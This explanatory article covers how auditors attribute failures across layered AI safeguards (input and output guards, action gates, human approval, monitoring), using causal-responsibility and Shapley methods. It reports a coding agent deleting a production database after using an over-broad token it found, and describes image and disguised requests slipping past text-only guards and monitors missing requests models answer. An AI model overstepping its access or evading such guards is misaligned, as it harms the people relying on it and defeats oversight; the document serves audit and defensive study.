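# How auditors attribute failures and verify compliance in AI systems with layered safeguards

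## The layers of an AI system and the questions an auditor asks

Companies that deploy AI models rarely rely on the model alone for safety. They also filter what users send and what the model writes back, check the commands that an AI agent tries to run, ask a person for approval, and continue monitoring after the work has ended. Each mechanism that can stop or flag something harmful is called a layer, or safeguard. Together the layers make up the stack, and the model they surround is the target model. When something goes wrong, or nearly does, someone has to work out which layer let it through and whether the company did what it said it would do.

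*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The paper uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one component tested in isolation. This error is easy to make with layered systems. A product can be badly protected even though its filter has excellent test scores, or come through an incident unharmed even though its filter failed.

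A coding agent is a program in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on a user's behalf. Suppose an employee asks one to tidy the company's cloud storage. The agent reads hundreds of files, drafts an email telling colleagues what it will remove, and proposes to delete a database that looks unused but is actually the live production database the company's customers depend on. The same gate checks the file reads, the email and the deletion.

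### From the request to the review afterwards

| Layer | What it reads | What it can do | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | The user's request | Score it for harm, so that the application can block, reroute or escalate it | The company that builds the application, or the model's developer |
| Target model with trained refusal | The conversation, and whatever its tools return | Decline, ask a question, or go ahead | The model's developer, through training |
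| Output guard | The model's response | Withhold it from the user | Usually the same company as for the input guard |
| Action gate | The proposed command, with part of its context | Allow it, deny it, or hand the decision to a person | The maker of the agent; administrators adjust the rules |
| Human approval | A prompt on the screen | Approve or reject | The user |
| Later monitoring | The trace, a step-by-step record of the session | Flag the session for review | Safety or security staff at the developer or the deploying company |

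The input guard checks the employee's message first. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind, which only supplies a signal. The surrounding application decides whether to let the request pass, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or escalate it to a person. Two companies can therefore run the same guard with different thresholds, and a harmful request may get through because the guard scored it inaccurately or because the threshold was lenient. In the storage example, the message contains nothing for the guard to detect, because a request to tidy up is harmless as written.

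The next layer is the target model, which its developer has trained to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls such training the first line of defence against misuse, but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all of it, and notes that separate input and output classifiers are now standard around frontier models. Refusal can also depend on information from elsewhere in the system. For example, OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to take a more cautious approach to refusals when the user has been flagged as potentially high risk. None of this helps the company with the storage problem, because the model mistook a live database for one no longer in use, and training against harmful requests does not cover honest mistakes.

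An output guard checks a response before the user sees it. In one of the set-ups in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the output guard checks a response only if the request that prompted it scored in a middle range. Every request in that study ends in one of four ways: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. These outcomes cover nearly every case for a chatbot, but an agent's reply may be a bland sentence about removing unused resources while the command that accompanies it is dangerous.

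So agents need an action gate, such as auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A classifier, itself a language model, reads the user's messages and the exact commands that the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile instructions tend to arrive through them. As a result, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name of the item it proposes to delete or made it up. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reasons through whatever the first one flagged. The second pass cuts the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

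One entry in Anthropic's incident log resembles the storage example. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them to a pattern and issued a delete command. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. But Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without running the classifier. Unlike the imaginary company's gate, a real product's gate may not check every action, so an auditor first has to find out which ones it checks.

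If the gate refers a decision to a person, or if the company has no gate, a person decides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its own gate, and the testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own data at risk. Engineers might do much better when a prompt concerns their own production database.

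Monitoring is the last layer. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end, including both tool use and the model's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. It covers much that Claude Code's gate is designed to exclude, but it runs too late to prevent damage such as the deletion of a database.

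### A deletion that happened

Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database at the cloud host Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine, and the token had the widest permissions Railway issues. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion as it would have for any authenticated caller. Someone who deleted the same volume by hand on Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay.

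Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the customer, PocketOS founder Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding infrastructure more than the model. He cited an API that required no confirmation, tokens that worked across environments, and backups stored on the same volume as the live data. Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. The model generated this explanation after the event, so although it may be right, an auditor cannot treat it as a log.

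For a while, PocketOS rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab mentions two kinds of backup but doesn't say which one supplied the restored data. The recovery reduced the harm from a lost business record to a few days of emergency work, but the layers around the agent had performed no better than they first seemed to.

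### Three questions with different answers

After such an event, an auditor can ask what produced the outcome, whether each layer did its job, and whether the developer did what it was obliged to do or had promised. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar set of questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. It helps to treat each layer's performance as a separate question because it requires different evidence. The trace of a single event can help explain what produced the outcome, though it often cannot establish the cause alone. To judge whether a gate does its job, the auditor needs many test cases and a specification to compare the results with. To judge whether the developer met its obligations, the auditor needs the laws, contracts and published policies that set them, and proof of what the developer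 actually did.

Suppose that in the storage example the gate lets the deletion through, the employee clicks "approve", and the command fails because the agent's access token expired that morning. The database survives because of the expired token, even though both the gate and the employee failed to stop the deletion. A company that counts incidents by harm done would count none. *AgentTriage* (2026), a tool for diagnosing security failures in agents, records a successful defence when a safeguard explicitly blocked a forbidden action, and separately notes which layer blocked it. A forbidden call that merely failed still counts as an attempted attack.

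Now suppose the token is valid, so the company loses its database. If the gate's specification allows it to miss up to 20% of such actions, slightly more than the 17% that Anthropic measured for its own gate, then occasional misses are expected, and a single miss can't show whether the gate met its specification. Even Anthropic's measurement rests on only 52 actions, about nine of them missed, which leaves a margin of error from roughly 9% to 30%. Whether anyone should accept a 20% miss rate for production databases is a separate question. If that rate is too high, the fault lies with whoever wrote or accepted the specification.

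Or suppose that the gate blocks the deletion as designed, but the developer had promised its customers to test the gate on destructive commands before every update and skipped the test before the latest one. The developer broke its promise even though the database is intact.

An auditor sometimes cannot determine whether a system met its obligations. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. In their example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent retried with altered content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, nobody can tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of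 the relevant steps record, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains. For example, a company might require that a person approve every deletion of production data. If the log marks each deletion "approved" but omits the approval source (a person, an earlier permission or an automatic policy), an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the company followed its rule.

### One gate for many kinds of action

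The gate in the example is a shared safeguard, a layer that checks several kinds of action, or the actions of several agents, under one set of rules. Companies have good reasons to build them. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes a unified layer that replaced separate services for checking personal data and unsafe content, each of which added delay. Different teams had written what was meant to be the same rule in slightly different ways, the versions drifted apart, and engineers had to repeat every fix in each service. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes a similar case for companies with many agents. It gives each agent its own functional boundaries but keeps the list of known attack patterns in one place, so a pattern added once applies to every agent.

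*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a paper on a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, proposes sending every tool call through a single gateway. Security administrators run the gateway, which takes the burden off individual users. But it can become a single point of failure, and somebody has to decide in advance whether calls go through or stop when it is down.

A shared gate is easy to summarize in a single score, but the auditor then loses detail because the most common or most heavily tested kind of action dominates that score. Anthropic's gate missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company. Anthropic reports the two rates separately, but if it had pooled them, the miss rate would have been about 6%, and a reader would have thought the gate nearly three times as reliable against overstepping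 as the test found. The gap between the two rates may partly reflect the difference between real and synthetic cases, as well as the kind of action. The storage agent's traffic is even more lopsided, with hundreds of reads, one email and one deletion. Auditors can recover the detail by testing each action class separately, where a class is a group of actions that share an effect, a source of authority or a level of risk.

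One layer can also hide how another behaves. In the Jev study, the target model on its own answered 349 of 520 harmful requests. With an input filter in front of it, the model answered only two, because the filter blocked 517 and let three through. The final count alone doesn't show how often the model would answer harmful requests without the filter.

Human approval is also a shared safeguard, and perhaps the one that sharing weakens most. The employee who has to notice the deletion has been clicking through prompts about reads and emails all afternoon. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Many harmless requests of one kind can thus weaken the check on a dangerous request of another kind, and the approval will look ordinary in the log.

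### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the usual terms for an auditor's access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as a neural network's activations or the probabilities it uses to sample words. White-box access is full access to the system, including the model's weights and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor additional information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as internal documents and test results.

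The terms for levels of access don't have settled definitions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify access by the evidence an investigator can obtain. Their gray box includes the logs, prompts and tool-call traces of a deployed system, but not the model's internals. An auditor who reports "gray-box access" may therefore have seen activations without logs, or the reverse, and logs are usually more useful for determining which layer acted. Researchers also disagree about what access regulators have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, while Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list regulators with gray-box or white-box access, and outside researchers and users with black-box access.

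Whoever runs a layer holds the evidence about it. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had the model's weights, Cursor's maker had built the agent, PocketOS had the machine where the token was stored, and Railway had the API and the backups. An auditor with full access to only one of these companies would have had to rely on the others for evidence about the rest of the stack.

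## Why an outcome does not show which layer failed

Even an auditor with full access to all four companies in the PocketOS case would have had trouble identifying which layer failed. When any one of several layers can stop an action, the outcome depends on all of them, and the usual test for a cause gives odd results. Lawyers and philosophers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed, and computer scientists have since formalized it mathematically.

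### Three layers and the but-for test

Under the but-for test, the usual test of causation in law and elsewhere, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose the company from the storage example puts three layers between its agent and the database: a list of forbidden commands, a classifier and an employee's approval. All three check the proposed deletion, and any one can stop it.

If the agent deletes the database, all three layers must have missed the command. The database would have survived if the list, the classifier or the employee had stopped the command, so each miss is a but-for cause, and the but-for test can't single one out. Many other things are also but-for causes, such as the agent's proposal and the permissions on its access token. This reasoning assumes that blocking the command would have prevented the deletion, but an agent that rewords a blocked command and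 tries again might have deleted the database anyway.

Now suppose that all three layers would stop the deletion, and the database survives. If any one of the classifier, the list and the employee had failed, the other two would still have stopped the command. No layer passes the but-for test, even though the database would be gone if all three had failed. This is called overdetermination, which means that the outcome has more than enough causes, so no single one is necessary.

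Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate both situations with two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest. In one version the forest burns only if both drop a match, just as the database disappears only if every layer misses. In the other, either match is enough, as any one block is enough to save the database. Their definition counts each match as a cause in both versions. It describes the world as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others, and sets three conditions for an event X to be an actual cause of an outcome:

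1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, the outcome depends on X. Changing X removes the outcome, while leaving X as it was preserves the outcome, even if any of the other variables go back to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

An auditor can test whether the classifier's block is a cause by assuming that the list and the employee both miss. The database then survives if the classifier blocks and is lost if the classifier misses, so the block is a cause.

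*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened the second condition so that an investigator may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the three blocks together cause the database's survival, and each block is only part of that cause. This version suits an audit better because it distinguishes a harm that needed three misses from a rescue that needed only one block.

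A safeguard can have a clean record without having been tested. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. Under the older definitions of causation, the antidote is a cause of the survival because it would have mattered had there been poison. Under the newer one, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Similarly, if an agent proposes nothing dangerous all month, an auditor can learn almost nothing from a gate's clean record about how well it blocks dangerous actions.

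In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extend the all-or-nothing definition of cause to degrees of responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6.

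If the database was deleted, any one layer could have prevented it by blocking the deletion, so each layer's miss has responsibility 1. If all three layers would have blocked the deletion, two would have to miss before the third mattered, so each block has responsibility 1/3. If only two would have blocked it, each block has responsibility 1/2, and if only one would have, its block has responsibility 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this number to measure fault tolerance. A responsibility of 1/3 means that the system could have withstood any two failures. A deletion that only one layer would have blocked is a near miss, but from outside it looks the same as one that all three would have blocked.

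### When the later layers never run

In real stacks, the layers usually run in order. If the list blocks a command, the command never reaches the classifier or the employee. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet most people would call it the cause.

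If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. When they add variables for whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. They conclude that the model must include something that would have been different if the other candidate had been the real cause. In a murder trial, that might be the side on which the bullet entered. In a stack of safeguards, it is a log field identifying the layer that blocked the action. If the log reads only "denied", an auditor cannot tell from it whether the list or the employee stopped the deletion.

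Even a log that names the layer leaves a gap. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ stand for whether each layer would block the command if it saw it, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for whether it did:

- b₁ = w₁
- b₂ = w₂ and not b₁
- b₃ = w₃ and not b₁ and not b₂

The log holds only the b values. Once the list blocks, b₂ and b₃ are both "no", whatever w₂ and w₃ are.

The list's degree of responsibility now depends on verdicts that the later layers never gave. It is 1/3 if both later layers would have blocked, 1/2 if one would have, and 1 if neither would. It is also 1 if the investigator is allowed to suppose that the list missed and the later layers inexplicably failed to act on what they saw, but Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out such settings as unreasonable. An auditor could estimate the degree of responsibility. If each later layer would have blocked with a probability of 90%, independently of the other,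 the expected value is 0.81 × 1/3 + 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.37. But the blocked case is no evidence for the 90% figure or for independence, and layers may well miss the same cases.

An ordered stack leaves a fuller record of its failures than of its successes. A deletion that gets past all three layers can leave three verdicts in the log, but if the first layer blocks it, the log has only one.

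### Dividing the outcome into shares

The three degrees of responsibility for the deleted database add up to 3. Anyone who wants shares that add up to 1 can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Imagine the players joining one at a time, in every possible order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the formula for n players and a function v that assigns a payoff to every group S:

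φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every group S that includes player i. This is the only rule that gives interchangeable players equal shares, gives nothing to players who add nothing, distributes the whole payoff, and makes a player's share in two combined games equal the sum of their shares in each.

For the deleted database, the payoff is 1 only when all three misses are present, so the last miss to join gets the whole payoff. For the rescued database, one block is enough, so the first block to join gets it. Each miss comes last in a third of the orders and each block comes first in a third, so every share is one third in both cases.

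| What the three layers do | Database | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three miss | Gone | 1 for each miss | 1/3 for each miss |
| All three would block | Safe | 1/3 for each block | 1/3 for each block |
| Two would block, one misses | Safe | 1/2 for each block | 1/2 for each block |
| One blocks, two miss | Safe | 1 for the block | 1 for the block |

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing an agent's failures to particular steps, uses Shapley values for failures that need two bad steps. If the other step stays bad during the test, each step looks fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2. If the other step runs again with fresh randomness, each looks irrelevant. The paper treats both results as wrong and a split of 0.5 each as right, but the first result is correct for an engineer who wants to know which repairs would have prevented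 the failure, since repairing either step would have. A split of 0.5 each is more useful for dividing damages, though American tort law doesn't always divide them that way. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from whichever liable party can pay.

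Shapley values are more informative when the layers have unequal roles. Suppose a gate can stop a deletion alone, while a monitor and an on-call engineer can stop it only together, because the monitor raises an alarm and the engineer cancels the job. If all three are ready to act, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the gate and 1/6 for each of the others. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses a case with the same structure to show that the degree of responsibility does not reflect how many decisive groups a player belongs to.

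Both numbers describe a layer's position in the stack during one event. An auditor can't use them to determine how often the layer misses, whether the miss breached a requirement or which repair is cheapest. A classifier that misses one deletion in a thousand and an employee who approves everything get equal shares when both miss the same deletion.

Researchers who work with these measures are cautious about them. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which builds on Shapley values, does not present its framework as a definitive account of responsibility. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording and investigating the actions of AI agents, holds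 that no formal measure tracks human judgment reliably, so its system reports the evidence and the measure but never a verdict.

### Different stacks with identical outputs

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows how each layer behaved, or would have behaved, but often the auditor has only the outputs. Suppose four companies each run a chatbot that combines a guard with a model trained to refuse. An auditor sends each chatbot the same 1,000 harmful requests. All four answer the same ten and refuse the rest with the same stock message.

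| Company | Model alone would answer | Guard alone would let through | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Company A's guard does nothing, and company B's model refuses nothing. At C, each layer stops 90% of the requests, including most of those the other misses. At D, both layers are excellent but miss the same ten requests. The auditor cannot use any statistic computed from the outputs to tell the companies apart, because the outputs are identical. The differences matter because, if users find a way to defeat the model's refusals, A's chatbot will answer all 1,000 requests, while B's will still answer only ten.

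Each layer can either block or miss, so three layers have eight possible patterns. The outcome shows only whether all three layers missed, so auditors can't use it to tell the other seven patterns apart. If the layers run in order and a log records which one blocked, auditors can sort the eight patterns into four groups, but they still can't distinguish among the four patterns in which the first layer blocks.

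### Interventions that separate the layers

The auditor has to interfere with the four companies' systems to tell the companies apart. Without the guard, A and D would each give ten harmful answers, C would give 100 and B would give 1,000. To separate A from D, the auditor must also test the guard without the model's refusals. Researchers remove layers in this way to measure what share of a chatbot's refusals comes from the model.

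Overdetermination can also mislead an auditor who only removes layers one at a time. If each of three layers would block on its own, removing any one changes nothing, and the auditor might conclude that none of them matters. An exact Shapley calculation uses all eight combinations of the three layers being on or off.

The auditor can instead run all the layers in parallel without enforcement, so that every layer judges every case. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected verdicts from a rule layer and four language-model judges on each of 1,119 labelled agent actions. This design shows which harmful actions every layer misses, and therefore which ones the whole stack misses. It also shows the stack's false alarms, which need only one layer to raise them.

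Yang's actions were written test cases, so letting one through did no harm. In a live system, some safeguard must stay in force while the layers record what they would have done. Some layers are also hard to run this way. If the input guard has already blocked a request, the output guard has no response to check, so the auditor must have the model write one in isolation. If employees must also judge commands that a gate has already blocked, the extra prompts may make them less attentive.

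To replay a single event, the auditor restores the recorded state, changes one thing, such as the classifier's verdict, and runs the system forward. Unlike a fixed list of rules, a language model may give different verdicts on the same input, and *Causal Agent Replay* warns that running forward from a changed step also repeats the sampling at every later random step. The auditor therefore needs many runs to estimate how much the change altered the chance of harm. The replay must also use the same model version as the original run. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's study, one judge ran on a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only trace was a field that recorded the model on each call.

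*HANSARD* grades evidence along these lines. Correlations in a trace support only hypotheses. A sealed trace, with proof that it is complete, supports a description of what the system recorded. A causal claim also needs evidence about what would have happened otherwise, which is easiest to get in an artificial setting. *AUDITA* (2026), which tests attribution methods, gets the correct answers for its benchmark by exactly re-executing incidents in a deterministic multi-robot facility. Investigators can rarely re-execute real incidents this way.

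### The systems-safety objection

Many safety engineers think that looking for a failed component is often the wrong approach. Reason (2000), a psychologist writing on human error, argued that focusing on individuals isolates unsafe acts from the system around them. Leveson points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that an investigator who works backwards from an accident can always add an earlier event, so the "root cause" is the event at which the investigator chose to stop. When the purpose is to assign blame, investigators often stop once they find someone suitable to blame.

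Leveson uses the example of the American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance for an approach called Rozo and typed R into the flight computer. But R was the code for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that link these undisputed events, including a skipped check by the other pilot, charts that used different identifiers from the computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence. An investigator of the PocketOS deletion could likewise stop at the agent, the token, the API or the backups.

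Some accidents involve no failed component. Leveson writes that the components of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander met their requirements, and that both craft were lost because of how their components' behaviour combined. The same can happen with safeguards. Suppose the classifier must refer unclear deletions to a person, and the approval screen must show the exact command, which identifies the database by a string of digits. The classifier refers the deletion and the screen shows the command, so both meet their specifications, but the employee can't tell what the digits mean and approves the deletion.

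Adding layers does not always prevent failures. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, and every software problem found in flight came from the part that managed the redundancy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. Because better records can't reveal a decisive step in such cases, the paper attributes the harm to the participating agents together. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that standard tools such as fault trees rely on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

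The objection is a sound warning about root causes, but someone still has to decide what to change and who pays. A repair has to change something specific, such as a permission, a screen or a procedure, but it doesn't have to be at the point of failure. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave API deletions the delay that its dashboard already had, although the API had worked as designed. An investigator can use the but-for test to check whether each proposed change would have prevented the loss, without having to call anything the root cause. Courts also have to name the parties who must pay, even when several share the liability.

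Causal theorists accept much of Leveson's point about choice. For Halpern and Pearl, an event is a cause only relative to a model, and anything the model leaves out cannot be a cause. For example, oxygen cannot be a cause in a model of a forest fire that has no variable for it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage because it moves the dispute to which model better represents the world. An auditor whose model contains only the three layers has ruled out the token's permissions as a cause before the investigation begins. The audit report should therefore list the model's variables so that others can dispute the choice.

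### Cause, fault and blame

As the storage example showed, a miss that causes harm isn't always a fault, and a developer can be at fault even if they caused no harm. To determine fault, an auditor has to compare conduct with a requirement, which causal analysis alone doesn't provide.

Blame depends on what a person knew before acting. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the person's expected degree of responsibility, given the probabilities they assigned to the possible situations. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

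Suppose the list and the classifier have already missed the deletion, and the employee approves it believing there is a 2% chance that the database is live. The employee's degree of blame is 0.02. If the screen carried a "production" label that the employee should have read, a lawyer would use the probability that a careful reader would have assigned, raising the figure to nearly 1. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have considered what a person believed before acting, what the person should have believed, and what the person believed afterwards. Their measure leaves out the person's intentions and available alternatives, so it does not settle moral responsibility.

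This calculation makes little sense for a classifier, so questions of blame concern the people who built, configured or relied on it. *HANSARD* treats accountability as a separate step, which traces an agent's actions to the people or organisations it acted for and weighs what they could have foreseen and controlled. Reason argues for making these distinctions carefully because people will report errors only if they agree on where blameless actions end and blameworthy ones begin. An auditor who treats every miss as blameworthy will probably receive fewer reports.

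## Experiments that separate the model's refusals from the guard's blocks

The four companies in the last example produced identical outputs, but each of them could find out more than an outside auditor, because a company knows what its own guard writes. A guard that blocks a request puts a fixed message in place of the model's answer. No response can therefore be both a block and a refusal by the model, so an auditor can count the two separately. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, search stored responses for the guard's exact message, then use a judge (another language model) to find the model's own refusals among the rest. From the two counts they calculate the guard's share:

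guard share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

In one test of 100 harmful requests, the guard blocked 28, and the model refused 34 of the 72 that reached it. The guard share was 28/(28 + 34), or 45%, so the model stopped more requests than the guard, which would normally get the credit. This share can be calculated from the stored responses without new tests. If the guard and the model use the same stock message, as at the four companies, the system must also log which one produced it.

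### What the guard could read

Zhang and colleagues placed WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They varied what the guard could read and kept the harmful requests and the judge the same.

When the request arrived as an image, the guard received only a line of placeholder text and blocked nothing, so its share of the stopped requests was 0%. When the attacker disguised a written request and the guard read it as sent, the guard blocked 28 to 30 requests in 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard's share was 41% to 45%. When the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 in 100 and the model refused about one of the other two, which raised the guard's share to 99%.

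A deployed guard receives images and disguised requests, but never the plain request behind a disguise. Zhang and colleagues trace the 99% setting to test software with a single prompt field, which can't hold both what the attacker sent and what the benchmark recorded. The same flaw affected ECSO, a defence that has the model re-check its own answers. Its largest measured benefit shrank from 63 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 3 once it was given only what an attacker would have sent. The researchers also examined the code of four other test programs. Some of it allowed the same mistake, but they found no published result inflated by it.

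The refusal count can also be high when the guard blocks nothing. With the requests in images and InternVL3 as the target model, the judge counted 100 refusals out of 100 with a guard that reads images and 91 with a text-only guard. The image-reading guard had blocked 99 requests, but the text-only guard had blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. The text-only guard also let through all 200 harmless image requests, as expected of a guard that receives no images.

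Pixtral refuses far fewer of these requests on its own. With no guard, 60% of the attacks on it succeeded. With a text-only guard, 59% to 61% succeeded, and with the image-reading guard, 2% did. A company that trusted the text-only guard because of those 91 refusals would lose most of its protection if it switched from InternVL3 to Pixtral. But the image-reading guard also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in images, and 81 of 100 harmless ones chosen for the benchmark because they look suspicious.

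### Refusals counted and harm prevented

Zhang and colleagues warn that the guard share divides up a system's refusals and does not measure the harm the system prevents. The four companies show how much the guard share and the harm prevented can differ. Suppose each company runs the guard first, so the model sees only what the guard lets through.

| Company | Guard blocks | Model refuses | Guard share | Extra harmful answers without the guard |
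|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 990 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 990 | 0 | 100% | 990 |
| C | 900 | 90 | 91% | 90 |
| D | 990 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

B and D have the same guard share, but only B depends on its guard, because D's model would refuse everything its guard blocks. The share doesn't capture this difference because the guard acts before the model can respond, which is the pre-emption problem again.

The gap appears in real tests too. In the test with a 45% guard share, attacks succeeded 57% of the time without the guard and 48% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In another test, the share was slightly lower, at 41%, but the guard cut successful attacks from 51% to 31%. When Zhang and colleagues sent the requests as plain text, WildGuard blocked all 100 for both models. Its share was 100% each time, yet it reduced successful attacks by 5 percentage points for InternVL3 and 45 for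 Pixtral.

A response can also count as both a refusal and a successful attack, which the formula does not account for. In the 45% test, a second judge found harmful content in 13 of the 34 model refusals, because the model had declined and then partly answered. An auditor should therefore report the guard share alongside the attack success rate with and without the guard.

### Recall on the requests the model would answer

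Developers usually rate a guard by its recall, the share of harmful requests that it flags. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) argues that this credits the guard for flagging requests that the target model would have refused anyway. He measured recall separately on the requests the model answers and those it refuses.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each that stated the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. He sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions and only 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 86% of those, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so the indirect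 versions weren't just milder requests.

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were guards that read text, and three were detectors that read the target model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a request. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so he set each one's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users.

Every monitor flagged a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. On the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones, a ratio of 6.4. The three activation detectors flagged 66% to 71% of the refused requests and 21% to 24% of the answered ones. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 63% and 55%, a ratio of 1.1, though its ratio rose to 2.0 on the direct versions. Allowing the four guards more false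 alarms narrowed the gap, but their average ratio was still 1.7 at a false alarm rate of 10%.

Ordinary recall hides this because it is a weighted average:

recall = (share answered × recall on answered) + (share refused × recall on refused)

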